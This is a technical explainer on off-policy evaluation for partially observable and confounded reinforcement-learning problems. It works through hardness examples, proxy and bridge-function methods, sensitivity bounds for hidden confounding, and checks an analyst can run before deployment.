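| Logging policy | Target policy | Model-free | Model-based, single-step revealing | Model-based, multi-step revealing |
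|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memoryless | Memoryless | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Memoryless | Has memory | No | Yes | Yes |
| Has memory | Has memory | No | Yes | Open in 2025 |

The second row shows that a log from a memoryless policy can be enough to evaluate a policy with memory. Zhang and Jiang take this as a reason to collect data with memoryless policies that explore widely.

The difference in the last row arises because the environment produces the current observation before the logging policy acts. Given the latent state, the probability of that observation therefore doesn't depend on the policy's memory. The rest of the future includes logged actions, which do depend on that memory.

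### Why a more flexible model can be worse

Zhang and Jiang show that the first step of the method, discarding candidates, matters. They do this by giving the models more latent states than the environment has.

In their example, the true environment has a single state until the end, and only the last choice between Left and Right affects the reward. Both candidate models use the entire sequence of past actions as their latent state. One behaves like the true environment. The other differs only after an unbroken run of Rights, where it wrongly predicts a reward of 1 for going Right once more. The target policy always goes Right, so this error changes the policy's predicted value from 0 to 1. But the two models assign the same probability to every episode except the all-Right one, which a log of realistic size won't contain if the logging policy chooses each action by coin toss.

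Maximum likelihood can't distinguish between the candidates without the first step. If the first step requires single-step revealing, it rules out both, because a blank observation gives no information about such a detailed latent state.

All the candidate models must satisfy the revealing condition, not just the true environment. Zhang and Jiang prove that, when the logging policy is memoryless, the candidates may even have the wrong number of latent states, as long as every candidate satisfies multi-step revealing and one of them closely reproduces the observable data. This matters in practice because the latent states are a modelling choice, and an analyst can't count them directly.

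### The two-lane construction

Zhang and Jiang conjectured that the open case in their table was intractable. Jajoo proved this in September 2026 using two environments. An analyst who knows both environments completely still needs an enormous log to tell them apart.

An agent moves through two lanes that look identical. At each step it can take an upper gate, which leads to lane 0, take a lower gate, which leads to lane 1, or continue in its current lane. At the first step it has no lane yet, and continuing leads to lane 0 in one environment and lane 1 in the other. The two environments are otherwise identical.

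Every observation before the last is blank. The final observation is 1 with probability 1/4 in lane 0 and 3/4 in lane 1, and the reward equals this observation. The target policy always continues, so its value is 1/4 in the first environment and 3/4 in the second.

The logging policy chooses each action with probability 1/3 at the first step. After that, it tends to repeat itself:

| What the logging policy remembers | Continue | Upper gate | Lower gate |
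|---|---|---|---|
| No gate so far | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Last gate was upper | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 |
| Last gate was lower | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 |

As soon as the agent passes through a gate, the gate determines its lane in both environments, and everything that follows has the same probability in both. An episode is informative only if the logging policy continues at every step before the last, which happens with probability

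$$\frac13\left(\frac23\right)^{H-2}.$$

The best possible estimator discards all other episodes. It counts the final observations in the episodes it keeps and picks the environment that matches the majority, tossing a coin if there is a tie. Importance sampling also gives no weight to the discarded episodes.

Jajoo calculated how many episodes this estimator needs to get within 1/8 of the true value with 90% probability:

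| Steps per episode | Informative episodes | Episodes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 in 7 | 43 |
| 12 | 1 in 173 | 1,110 |
| 24 | 1 in 22,445 | 143,982 |

Each requirement amounts to about 6.4 informative episodes on average. In simulations at six lengths, with 512 data sets per length, the estimator failed 8.6% to 10.2% of the time, which agrees with the calculation.

Two controls confirm that the difficulty comes from combining off-policy data with a lane that is hidden at the second step. If the analyst collects new episodes with the target policy, every episode is informative and seven are enough at any length. If the analyst keeps the logging policy but the lane is visible at the second step, four episodes are enough, because any episode that begins with "continue" identifies the environment.

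### How the coverage conditions hold anyway

The two-lane log looks good by the usual standards. Every action has a probability of at least 1/6. Within either environment, the past actions determine the lane, and each lane appears in the log at least a third of the time, so the uniform belief-coverage constant is at most 3. The multi-step revealing constant is at most 35/9, or about 3.9. None of these bounds gets worse as the episode gets longer.

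The revealing constant is small even though the observations are blank until the end, because the logging policy's actions depend on the lane. In each environment, the logging policy chooses one of the gates with probability 2/3 when the agent is in one lane and 1/6 when it is in the other, so the next logged action is evidence about the current lane.

If the logging policy were memoryless and chose each action with probability 1/3 at every step, its actions would carry no information about the lane. Only the final observation would, and only if no gate came first. With 12 steps, the revealing constant at the second step would be about 236,000, which correctly indicates a hard problem. The memory in Jajoo's logging policy makes the constant small without preserving any information about the first transition.

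The result therefore depends on what "revealing" means. Jajoo uses the definition from Zhang and Jiang's 2025 paper, which is based on the probability of each future given the latent state under the logging policy:

$$P_{\pi_b}(f_h \mid s_h) = \sum_{\tau_h} P_{\pi_b}(\tau_h \mid s_h)\, P_{\pi_b}(f_h \mid s_h, \tau_h).$$

This averages over all the histories that lead to the same latent state. Jajoo calls it the behaviour-marginal definition. The averaging is harmless if the logging policy is memoryless, because the history then makes no difference once the state is fixed. If the logging policy has memory, the average can differ from the probability after any particular history.

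In the environment where continuing first leads to lane 0, the agent is in lane 0 both after continuing and after using the upper gate. The belief is the same in both cases, but the probability that the next action is "continue" is 2/3 after continuing and 1/6 after using the upper gate. The proof for memoryless logging policies relies on a calculation from the belief alone, which cannot give both probabilities.

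Zhang and Jiang had already noted that their definition was awkward for logging policies with memory, because it weights all latent states equally even if some are rare in the log. They suggested weighting the states by how often they occur. Jajoo shows that this doesn't help, because the constant for the weighted version is at most 9 and the same log is still uninformative. The theorem doesn't rule out good estimates under the stronger assumption that the future reveals the state after each particular history.

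An analyst could also add the logging policy's memory to the latent state, which makes the policy memoryless again. There are then three combinations to cover, including "no gate so far". That combination has probability $\frac13(\frac23)^{h-2}$ at step $h$, so the belief-coverage constant grows exponentially. Here the logging policy causes the curse of memory, and three memory states are enough because one of them becomes rare.

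### Would informative observations help?

*Revealing After Overwriting* (Luo, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proves that requiring the observations alone to reveal the state isn't enough to fix the definition either. This requirement might seem to help because the clues in the two-lane example come from the logged actions.

The environment has a hidden bit. Some actions preserve the bit, and others reset it to a value that depends on the command. After a reset, the next observation shows the new bit with 90% accuracy. The logging policy remembers its latest command, which is correlated with the old bit, and uses this memory when choosing the next reset. The observation after the reset is therefore a clue to the old bit, even though the reset has replaced it.

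Two versions of the environment differ only in how the first action sets the bit. The target policy never resets, and its value is 1/4 in one version and 3/4 in the other. The logging policy preserves the bit with probability 1/4 at each step, so only a fraction $4^{-(H-1)}$ of episodes are informative. With 12 steps and up to about 800,000 episodes, any estimator is off by more than 1/8 with probability at least 3/8 in at least one of the versions. All the coverage and revealing constants are again independent of the episode length, although they are larger than Jajoo's (here the bounds are 113 for belief coverage and 245 for revealing).

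Luo and colleagues also give a condition under which evaluation works. For every candidate model, there must be a function of the future whose average equals the target policy's value given the latent state and each history. The same function must work whichever candidate is the true environment. Such a function is a stricter form of a future-dependent value function. If the condition holds and the log covers the histories and actions well, maximum likelihood needs a number of episodes polynomial in the episode length and in the largest mean square of these functions. The analyst doesn't need to know the functions.

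In a variant of the hard example, a function with the right average for each latent state can have a mean square below 2,660 at any length $H$. If the function must also have the right average after each history, the smallest possible mean square grows like $4^{H-2}$.

Another remedy is to have the logging policy sometimes read the bit with a sensor. If the sensor's error rates are known, the best time to read is before a reset erases the evidence. If the sensor has an unknown bias and all readings come before the reset, the number of episodes needed still grows exponentially with episode length, because the analyst can't separate the bias from the quantity of interest. Readings after a reset can't recover the old bit, but they can calibrate the sensor, since the distribution of the new bit is known. With a fixed average number of both kinds of reading per episode, the number of episodes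 needed no longer depends on their length.

### Grouping similar beliefs

The negative results are for worst cases, so guarantees are still possible in environments and policies with more structure. Zhu and Lu provide some by grouping histories that lead to similar beliefs.

With two latent states, a belief is a single probability. Dividing the range from 0 to 1 into ten equal intervals puts every history into one of ten groups, however long the episode is, whereas 20 steps with two actions and two observations produce about $10^{12}$ different histories. The log only has to cover the groups. These groups appear only in the proof, so the analyst doesn't construct them or compute any beliefs.

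This works if histories in the same group are similar enough for evaluation. Zhu and Lu therefore assume that the policy's action probabilities and its value change by at most a constant times the change in the belief. The optimal policy's value always meets this condition. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, a change of 0.1 in the belief (measured as the sum of absolute differences) changes the optimal value by at most 1, on a scale of 0 to 10. Other policies may react sharply to small changes in the belief, and the constants can then be exponentially large.

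Smaller groups reduce the error from treating different beliefs as the same, but the log then has to cover more groups. Zhu and Lu balance these two effects in their guarantee for squared Bellman residuals with double sampling. Their error bound would fall as $n^{-1/4}$ if the coverage constant for the groups stayed fixed, but the constant usually increases because the groups must shrink as the log grows.

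In their example, every belief is a combination of $m$ basic patterns, and the number of groups grows as $n^{m/2}$. They assume that the coverage constant is only about the $2m$-th root of this number, or $n^{1/4}$. The square root of the constant multiplies the error, which gives the slow $n^{-1/8}$ rate from the previous section. This rate is polynomial, but it depends on that favourable coverage assumption and on double sampling.

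### Policies that forget

The results for future-dependent value functions are more practical, because they use ordinary logged episodes and address the curse of memory directly. For these results, Zhu and Lu group histories by their last $T$ steps. They assume that, under each policy, the action probabilities after two histories with the same last $T$ steps differ by at most a small amount, which shrinks as $T$ grows.

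For example, suppose a policy acts on a running average in which each reading counts half as much as the next, and its action probabilities change smoothly with that average. Anything that happened more than seven steps ago changes the average by less than 1% of its range. With two actions and two observations, there are about 16,000 possible seven-step windows. Halving the allowed error adds one step to the window and quadruples the number of windows, so this number grows only as the square of the required precision. It doesn't depend on episode length.

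Zhu and Lu show that for policies like this, where the necessary window grows with the logarithm of the precision, the error can fall as $n^{-1/4}$, so halving it takes 16 times as much data. They again assume that coverage is considerably better than the worst case. They also assume that the candidate functions depend only weakly on the distant past, and that realizability and completeness hold for the version of the problem with shortened memory.

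Their first version of this guarantee also requires an environment in which the last $T$ steps nearly determine the belief. A second version drops that requirement and shortens only the policies' memory, so a hidden room that never changes does not by itself rule out the guarantee. This is an advantage over using the whole history as the state, where the analysis has to simplify the environment too. The second version also supports Zhang and Jiang's suspicion that structure in the policy could overcome the curse of memory.

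### Why the positive and negative results are compatible

The target policy in Jajoo's example always continues, so it needs no memory, but the logging policy's next action depends on which gate the agent passed through, no matter how many times it has continued since. Two histories that pass through different gates and then continue ten times agree on their last ten steps, but the probability of the upper gate is 2/3 after one and 1/6 after the other. The same is true for any number of steps, so the window of recent steps has to grow with the episode, and the number of possible windows grows exponentially. Jajoo points out that three memory states can therefore require an arbitrarily long window.

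Grouping histories by belief gives only two groups in the two-lane example once the environment is fixed, but the analyst doesn't know which environment is the true one and so can't tell which histories belong together. An episode without gates belongs with those whose last gate was the lower one if the first "continue" leads to lane 1, and with those whose last gate was the upper one if it leads to lane 0. Zhu and Lu assume that every candidate function gives similar values to histories with similar beliefs. A class that satisfies this in the true environment can't contain the correct value function for the other one, so the analyst would need to know which environment is true to choose the class.

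Zhu and Lu acknowledge that grouping doesn't always help. If every history leads to its own latent state with certainty, no two beliefs are close, so no histories can be grouped. The advantage also disappears if the log is very large relative to the episode length, because the groups become so small that each contains only one history.

An analyst can check whether the two policies forget, since forgetting, unlike the coverage constants, depends only on their known action probabilities. If the logging policy still reacts to something from the start of the episode, a small revealing constant in a fitted model isn't a good reason to trust the estimate.

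## What if the logging policy acted on information the log does not contain?

Suppose a hospital wants to know how many patients would survive if it gave everyone a certain drug. Half the patients are severe cases and half are mild. The doctor can tell them apart by examining them, but the log doesn't contain this information:

| Severity (not logged) | Survival with the drug | Survival without it | Share the doctor treats |
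|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Mild | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

The drug helps both groups. Treating everyone would give a survival rate of 70%, and treating no one would give 50%. In the log, however, 54% of treated patients survive and 74% of untreated ones do, because the doctor mostly treats the patients who are more likely to die. Comparing the logged survival rates would suggest that the drug lowers survival by 20 percentage points, when it raises survival by that amount.

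As in the earlier example with wealthier patients, importance sampling doesn't correct for this. The doctor treats half of all patients, so each treated patient gets a weight of 2, and the estimate is $2 \times (0.225 + 0.045) = 0.54$.

If the log stored the probability of treatment for each patient, importance sampling would return 0.7. In *Proximal Reinforcement Learning*, Bennett and Kallus (2021) credit Chandak and colleagues with showing that this works under very general confounding. The log can include that probability when an automated system chooses the treatment, but a doctor usually can't say what it was.

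Without the information the doctor acted on, no method can find the right value from this log alone. Exactly the same data could come from a hospital where the doctor tosses a coin and the drug really does reduce survival from 0.74 to 0.54. The analyst needs either more measurements or an assumption about how strong the confounding is.

### Two imperfect measurements of severity

Suppose the log also contains an earlier test $x$ and a current reading $y$. Each equals 1 with probability 0.8 for a severe case and 0.2 for a mild one. Given the severity, $x$ and $y$ are independent of each other, of the doctor's choice and of survival. Statisticians call such measurements proxies.

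Treating $x$ and $y$ together as the state only raises the estimate from 0.54 to 0.60, because every combination of results still includes both severe and mild cases. Instead, we look for a function $b_V(y)$ whose average equals the survival rate with the drug, separately for severe and for mild cases. The earlier test provides the equations. Here are the treated patients, as shares of all patients:

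| Earlier test | Treated, $y=1$ | Treated, $y=0$ | Treated and survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x=1$ | 0.29 | 0.08 | 0.189 |
| $x=0$ | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.081 |

For each value of $x$, the function must account for the observed survivors:

$$0.29\,b_V(1) + 0.08\,b_V(0) = 0.189, \qquad 0.08\,b_V(1) + 0.05\,b_V(0) = 0.081.$$

The solution is $b_V(1) = 0.367$ and $b_V(0) = 1.033$, which averages 0.5 over severe cases and 0.9 over mild ones, as required. Across treated and untreated patients together, each reading occurs half the time, so the estimate is $(0.367 + 1.033)/2 = 0.7$. The same calculation for untreated patients gives $b_V$ values of 0 and 1 and the correct survival rate of 0.5.

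As with future-dependent value functions, the values exaggerate an inaccurate measurement to offset its errors, which makes the estimate noisier. By a large-sample calculation, a typical error of 0.1 requires about 630 patients, compared with about 63 if the log recorded severity. If both proxies were only 60% accurate, it would require about 29,000.

### From one decision to many

Tennenholtz and colleagues extended a 2018 result by Miao, Geng and Tchetgen Tchetgen from single decisions to whole episodes. In an episode, the previous observation can serve as $x$ and the current one as $y$, because both depend on the hidden state. (The paper calls them past and future observations, although the "future" one is the current observation.)

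For each step and action, the method forms a matrix of the probabilities of the current observation given the previous one. Inverting this matrix serves the same purpose as solving the two equations above. For every possible sequence of observations and actions, the method multiplies the corrected matrices for all steps by the target policy's action probabilities, then sums the results.

All of these matrices must be invertible, which requires the previous observation to be informative about the current one. The method would fail if the environment drew a new latent state at random at every step. It also needs an observation from before the first decision. If a matrix is nearly singular, small errors in the estimated probabilities can become large errors in the value.

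Tennenholtz and colleagues therefore also propose a "decoupled" model, which separates the observed part of the state from the hidden part. The hidden part produces its own observations, such as a doctor's notes that hint at how the patient looked. The matrices to invert then need only one row and column for each value of the hidden part. If there are more possible observations than hidden values, the analyst can choose a subset that gives a matrix that can be reliably inverted.

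The researchers tested this on simulated medical data. Each patient's medical state was recorded, but the doctor's mood and impression of the patient were hidden. A parameter between 0 and 1 controlled how strongly the hidden factors influenced treatment and reward. They generated 10 million four-step episodes in each of three environments.

In the typical environment, importance sampling became more biased as the parameter grew, and past 0.3 it wrongly ranked the target policy above the logging policy. The new estimate stayed accurate. The researchers searched for the other two environments to show less favourable cases. In one, nearly singular matrices made the new estimate noisy when confounding was strong. In the other, importance sampling was unbiased despite the confounding. Four steps and 10 million episodes are easy conditions, so the experiment mainly confirms that the formula works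 when data are plentiful.

The paper also states that importance sampling remains valid if the observed episode determines the total reward. The medical example suggests that this isn't enough. If the log records survival as the next observation, the observed episode determines the reward, but importance sampling still returns 0.54. The derivation assumes that, given the recorded past, the next observation has the same distribution under both policies. Confounding breaks this assumption because the doctor's choice is evidence of severity.

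### Using more observations and longer histories

A matrix with a row for every observation can't be invertible if there are more observations than latent states. *A Spectral Approach to Off-Policy Evaluation for POMDPs* (Nair and Jiang, 2021) instead requires only that the matrix's rank equal the number of latent states. The method compresses the matrix to that size, for example by keeping its leading singular vectors, and then inverts the smaller matrix.

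They also use the whole history as the past proxy. This can only help with the rank condition, since the history includes the previous observation.

Using several future observations in the same way doesn't work, because the doctor's action affects them. A patient's blood pressure tomorrow depends on today's treatment as well as today's severity, so it doesn't measure severity alone. Nair and Jiang avoid this problem with a method that recovers parts of the hidden model, but the method requires some reward to have a different probability in each latent state.

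In the experiments, each environment had two latent states, two observations and two actions. When the invertibility condition failed, the history-based estimator had negligible error with 6,000 episodes, while the original estimator often gave probabilities below 0 or above 1. Even when the condition held, the original estimator became less accurate at later steps.

Nair and Jiang also derived a version of importance sampling that converges to the right value. It was more accurate than the biased version in well-behaved environments with two steps, but often less accurate in longer episodes. An estimator that is correct with unlimited data can therefore do worse than a biased one on a log of realistic size.

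### Bridge functions and minimax estimation

Matrices become impractical when observations are continuous. Shi, Uehara and colleagues, in *A Minimax Learning Approach to Off-Policy Evaluation*, replace them with learned functions.

The function $b_V$ in the medical example is a value bridge function. It links the observation to the value given the latent state. With several steps, it satisfies a kind of Bellman equation:

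$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_b}\left[b_{V,h}(a_h,o_h) \mid a_h,\tau_h\right] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_b}\left[\pi_e(a_h \mid o_h)\Big(r_h + \sum_{a'} b_{V,h+1}(a',o_{h+1})\Big) \,\Big|\, a_h,\tau_h\right].$$

The estimate is the average of $\sum_a b_{V,1}(a,o_1)$ over the log. The equation holds the logged action fixed, so it doesn't contain the logging policy's action probabilities, which the analyst doesn't know.

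There is also a weight bridge function $b_W$, which depends on the past proxy. Its average, given the latent state and the action, is the density ratio for that state divided by the doctor's probability of choosing the action. In the medical example, for treating everyone, the average must be $1/0.9$ for severe cases and $1/0.1$ for mild ones. This gives $b_W = -1.85$ for $x=1$ and $12.96$ for $x=0$. Weighting the treated survivors by these numbers gives

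$$0.189 \times (-1.85) + 0.081 \times 12.96 = 0.7.$$

The doubly robust estimator combines the two functions. To estimate the value of treating everyone, it averages $b_V(y)$ over all patients and adds a correction from the treated ones, which is $b_W(x)$ times the difference between the outcome and $b_V(y)$. The result is still 0.7 if we replace $b_V$ with a constant 0.54 but keep the correct $b_W$, or if we keep $b_V$ but replace $b_W$ with a weight of 2 for every treated patient.

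Shi and colleagues learn both functions with the minimax approach. The helper functions for $b_V$ depend on the action and the past proxy, and those for $b_W$ depend on an action and the current or next observation. Shi and colleagues note that fitted-Q iteration, a popular method for learning policies, doesn't carry over as easily, because each of its regressions would be biased.

If both kinds of bridge function exist, the value estimate is correct whichever solution of the equations the algorithm finds. For both to exist, the proxies must contain enough information about the latent state. With finite function classes that satisfy realizability and completeness, the error bound falls as $n^{-1/2}$ and is proportional to the root mean square of the weight bridge function. A similar bound holds without completeness if the classes contain both bridge functions.

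In the first of two simulations, the state was a single number. The logging policy used the state, and the target policy used a noisy observation of it. With 200,000 data points, the new estimator and a standard method were about equally accurate when the noise was small, but the new estimator was clearly more accurate when the noise was larger. More data reduced the new estimator's error but did not change the standard method's bias.

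The second simulation was CartPole with noisy observations. The value-based, weight-based and doubly robust versions all did better than the corresponding methods that treat the observation as the state. Each result comes from only 10 runs. Both simulations increase confounding and hide the state at the same time, so they don't show how much of the improvement comes from correcting for confounding.

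### The proximal method and a sepsis test

Bennett and Kallus developed a similar method at about the same time. They treat an episode as a sequence of one-step problems like the medical example. In the problem for step $h$, the target policy has chosen all earlier actions and the logging policy chooses the rest. They show several ways to choose the proxies, and the choice limits which target policies the method can evaluate:

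| Past-side proxy ($x$) | Current proxy ($y$) | What the target policy may use |
|---|---|---|
| Previous observation | Current observation | Current observation only |
| Observation from $k$ steps ago | Current observation | The last $k$ steps |
| A part of the observation that only the log contains | The rest of the observation | Everything except the log-only part |

The last option suits a robot whose test runs used an expensive sensor that the final product won't have. If $k$ is large, the two proxies in the second option may be only weakly related, which makes the bridge functions harder to estimate.

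This method multiplies together one weight bridge function per step. Shi and colleagues point out that when the state is visible, it reduces to importance sampling over whole episodes, while their own method reduces to the density-ratio method. Bennett and Kallus expect the variance to grow roughly as the square of the episode length. But their bound contains the product of the largest weight at each step. Each of these weights exceeds 1 if the logging policy is random, so the growth may well be exponential.

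Their main experiment used a simulator of sepsis treatment. For a quarter of patients, the record said "not diabetic" whether or not they had diabetes, but the logging policy knew the truth. Each log contained 10,000 episodes of three steps, and the researchers repeated the evaluation 50 times. The target policy's true value was −2.275, which is worse than the logging policy's −1.799:

| Method | Average estimate | Root mean squared error | Ranked the two policies correctly |
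|---|---|---|---|
| Proximal, best single setting | −2.370 | 0.599 | 82% |
| Proximal, automatic setting | −2.459 | 0.258 | 100% |
| Observation treated as the state | −1.261 | 1.015 | 0% |

The standard method's estimates had a standard deviation of only 0.054, but they were wrong every time. This is partly because the researchers had chosen the target policy by optimising the same kind of naive model, which tends to overestimate the value of policies chosen this way. Analysts often do the same in practice, which makes the result more worrying.

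The proximal estimates depended heavily on the algorithm's settings. The automatic version tried 81 combinations of settings, discarded estimates outside the range of observed rewards, and took the median of the rest. This worked well here, but it is a rule of thumb without a guarantee. Bennett and Kallus also acknowledge that their estimates can be very noisy even in simple problems.

### Why these methods don't also cover unconfounded logs

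Methods for confounded logs don't handle unconfounded logs as a special case, because they assume that the logging policy acts on the latent state and not on the current observation. The proofs require the current observation to have the same distribution for treated and untreated patients of the same severity. Otherwise, a function that has the right average among treated severe cases could have a different average among all severe cases.

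Suppose a computer replaces the doctor and treats 90% of patients with $y=1$ and 10% of those with $y=0$. The log is now unconfounded, and importance sampling gives the correct value of 0.7. But 97% of the treated severe cases have $y=1$, compared with 80% of all severe cases. The solution to the bridge equation becomes $b_V(1) = 0.46$ and $b_V(0) = 1.89$, which gives an estimate of 1.17, an impossible survival rate.

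This excludes many ordinary logs, including the one in the CartPole experiment by Uehara and colleagues, where the logging policy acted on the noisy observation. Future-dependent value functions can handle such logs because they use the known action ratio to correct for the policy's dependence on the observation. They fail in the original medical example, where the analyst doesn't know the doctor's action probabilities given severity. Each approach therefore handles some logs that the other can't, and both can handle a policy that ignores the state and the observation, such as a coin toss.

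The analyst can partly avoid the restriction by treating some recorded variables as context, which the logging policy may use. Bennett and Kallus allow this, and the decoupled model allows something similar. But the analyst still needs a separate current proxy that the logging policy didn't use. For the computer above, that would mean a second reading that it never received.

An analyst usually can't tell from the data alone whether a proxy is valid, and has to know what the doctor looked at. A doctor who can examine the patient has often seen the test results too.

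### Bounds when there are no valid proxies

Without proxies, the analyst can still calculate a range for the value by assuming a limit on the confounding. Namkoong and colleagues, building on work by Paul Rosenbaum, assume that hidden information changes the odds of treatment by at most a factor of $\Gamma \geq 1$ between two patients with the same recorded history. A factor of 1 means no confounding. In the medical example, the odds are 9 to 1 for severe cases and 1 to 9 for mild ones, so the true $\Gamma$ is 81.

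The log shows how treated patients fared with the drug, but not how the untreated half would have fared. The assumption limits the difference. If 54% of treated patients survive, the odds of survival are 1.17. With $\Gamma = 2$, the corresponding odds for the untreated half must be between 0.59 and 2.35, which means a survival rate between 0.37 and 0.70. Averaging with the treated half gives a range of 0.45 to 0.62 for treating everyone. Here are the ranges for other values:

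| Assumed $\Gamma$ | Treat everyone (true value 0.7) | Treat no one (true value 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 0.45 to 0.62 | 0.66 to 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.32 to 0.73 | 0.48 to 0.85 |
| 81 | 0.28 to 0.76 | 0.39 to 0.87 |

At $\Gamma=2$, the ranges don't overlap, so an analyst who allows for this much confounding would still conclude that the drug is harmful. The ranges begin to overlap at about 2.4, and the range for treating everyone doesn't include the true value until $\Gamma$ reaches about 5.2. At the correct value of 81, the ranges are almost as wide as they would be with no assumption (0.27 to 0.77 and 0.37 to 0.87). The bounds are only as reliable as the choice of $\Gamma$, which the analyst can't determine from the log. Namkoong and colleagues recommend asking the people who made the decisions.

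Confounding at every step is much worse. In one of their examples, a hidden coin toss determines the outcome and the actions have no effect, but the logging policy slightly favours one action when the coin shows heads, which gives the good outcome. With $\Gamma=2$ and ten decisions, episodes in which this action is chosen every time are 32 times as likely to have a good outcome as a bad one. Importance sampling would estimate the value of always choosing this action as 0.97, when the true value is 0.5.

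They therefore focus on cases where only one decision is confounded. For example, a doctor might use unrecorded information when deciding whether to give antibiotics on arrival, after which the staff follow standard protocols. Dividing all positive rewards by $\Gamma$ gives a simple lower bound, but in the medical example with $\Gamma = 2$ this bound is 0.27, while a tighter one is 0.45. Their method finds the tighter bound by fitting a regression that penalises overestimates $\Gamma$ times as heavily as underestimates. The method still multiplies action ratios across the later decisions, and they found that estimation became difficult beyond about ten steps.

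In a sepsis simulation with a true $\Gamma$ of 5, policies that gave antibiotics at the start were compared with policies that did not. The tighter bounds supported the correct ranking up to an assumed $\Gamma$ of 5.6, whereas the simple bounds stopped supporting it at 1.75. Wide bounds can therefore still show which of two policies is better if the difference between the policies is large enough.

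*Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) considers how to choose a policy from a confounded log. A sharp bound is as narrow as the data and the assumption about confounding allow, so narrowing it further requires better measurements or a stronger assumption.

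## How far can such an estimate be trusted before deployment?

A confidence interval around an off-policy estimate usually accounts only for sampling noise. In the two-room example, a million episodes gave an interval of about 0.678 to 0.682 when the true value was 1. An estimate's trustworthiness therefore depends mostly on its assumptions, only some of which can be tested with the data.

### Which assumptions can the data check?

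| Assumption | What an analyst can check before deployment |
|---|---|
| The logging policy sometimes takes the target policy's actions | Yes, if both policies' action probabilities are known |
| The policies are memoryless, or soon forget | Yes, from the same probabilities |
| The observation can serve as the state | The log can refute this but not confirm it |
| A future-dependent value function exists | A residual that stays large is evidence against it |
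| The history reveals enough about the latent state | The log gives only a minimum number of latent states |
| The function classes are realizable and complete | Not in general |
| The log is unconfounded | Only by finding out how the actions were chosen |
| Conditions after deployment match the log | No |

The first row is the easiest to check. If both policies are computer programs, the analyst can compute every action ratio and look for episodes where the product of the ratios is very large. *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Thomas and Brunskill, 2016) proves a well-known fact that provides a second check: this product has an expected value of 1. Suppose the logging policy made each of 20 decisions by coin toss and the target policy is deterministic. A log of 10,000 episodes then has a 99% chance of containing no episode that matches the target policy's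 actions. In that case the average product is 0 instead of about 1, and the analyst can see that the log has no episodes importance sampling can use.

Passing this check doesn't rule out confounding. In the hospital example, half the patients get a weight of 2 and half get 0, so the average weight is exactly 1, but the estimate is still wrong.

To test whether an observation can serve as the state, the analyst can group episodes by an earlier event and compare the average fitted value with the average reward in each group. In the two-room example, treating $y$ as the state gives fitted values that average 0.68 after Left and 0.32 after Right, while the actual rewards are 1 and 0. With 100 episodes, the gap of 0.32 after Left is about nine times its standard error. The test only works for events in the log, so if the log contained only $y$ and the reward, the analyst could not detect the error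 by grouping episodes.

### What the rank of the data can show

The table of histories and futures gives some information about the number of latent states. If the logging policy is memoryless, the history and the future are independent given the latent state, so

$$P_{\pi_b}(f_h, \tau_h) = \sum_s P_{\pi_b}(f_h \mid s)\,P_{\pi_b}(s, \tau_h).$$

In matrix form, this is $M = FG$. $M$ has a row for each future and a column for each history, $F$ has a column for each latent state, and $G$ has a row for each latent state. The rank of a product can't exceed the rank of either factor, so the rank of $M$ is at most the number of latent states. The two-room table has rank 2, so there must be at least two latent states.

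But there may be more. In the earlier example with three rooms, where the signal is 1 with probability 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, choosing each first action a third of the time gives

$$M = \frac13\begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 0.5 & 0.2 \\ 0.2 & 0.5 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}.$$

This matrix has only two rows, so its rank can't reach 3 however large the log is. A second signal raises the rank to 3, but the analyst still can't rule out a fourth room. Two rooms might differ in a way that affects no recorded observation, or the logging policy might never visit one of them.

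If an analyst leaves the first action out of the two-room history, the table has one column and rank 1. That rank is consistent with a single latent state, so the analyst cannot tell from it that the wrong solutions described earlier are possible.

Sampling noise is another difficulty, because it nearly always gives an estimated table full rank. If the two-room signal were only 51% accurate, the second singular value would be 0.01 and would take about 10,000 episodes to exceed two standard errors. If the logging policy has memory, the factorisation fails and the rank may partly reflect that memory.

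### Why a log can't confirm realizability

*On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (Jiang, 2019) explains why assumptions about function classes are hard to test. A game-playing agent often shrinks the screen image before using it. We can count this step as part of the agent or part of the environment, and the algorithm behaves the same either way. But the state is the full image in the first case and the small image in the second, so the true value function can differ.

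His smallest example has two equally likely situations, one with a reward of 1 and the other with a reward of 0, and a single action. The function class contains only one candidate, which assigns 0.5 to both situations. This is the true value function if we treat the situations as one state with a random reward, but not if we treat them as separate states. The algorithm can't distinguish these descriptions because it only uses the candidate's values, which are the same in both.

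Jiang also proves that, for a certain function class and error tolerance, there are data sources at any log size for which no test of realizability does appreciably better than a coin toss. The value of a state is an average over what follows that exact state, and naturally collected data may contain that state only once. A hospital, for example, never sees two patients in exactly the same condition.

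Jiang therefore replaces these assumptions with ones about averages. For one-step problems, the main requirement is that some candidate function predict the right average reward under every policy derived from the class, even if it is wrong for individual states. We can estimate such averages from data, but checking every function and every policy would be a lot of work. Jiang suggests trying a varied set of distributions chosen with knowledge of the problem. This helps less in off-policy evaluation, because the analyst lacks data from the other policies.

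### How estimators perform when the state is hidden

The true value is known in simulated tasks, so we can measure how large the errors get. Thomas and Brunskill built one called ModelFail, which resembles the two-room example. The first action leads to a good or a bad state, the second step gives a reward of +1 from the good state or −1 from the bad one, and all states look the same. The logging policy chooses the good state with probability 0.88 and the target policy with probability 0.12, so the target policy's true value is −0.76.

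A model fitted as if the observation were the state predicts an average reward of 0.38 per step for every policy, because rewards in the model are unrelated to actions. Its error levelled off above zero as the log grew. A weighted doubly robust estimator, which corrects the model's prediction using importance weights, had a squared error orders of magnitude lower. It did about as well as weighted importance sampling alone, so the model contributed little.

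The ranking reversed in the ModelWin task, which has visible states and 20 steps. The fitted model's squared error there was about a tenth of any other method's. The best method therefore depends on whether important state is hidden, which the analyst may not know.

The MAGIC estimator is designed to avoid a choice between importance sampling and a model. It mixes estimates that use importance sampling for the first few steps and the model for the rest, and picks the mixture with the lowest estimated squared error. It estimates each one's bias from its distance to a confidence interval around the weighted doubly robust estimate. If importance sampling is very noisy, that interval is wide and the model's bias can go undetected.

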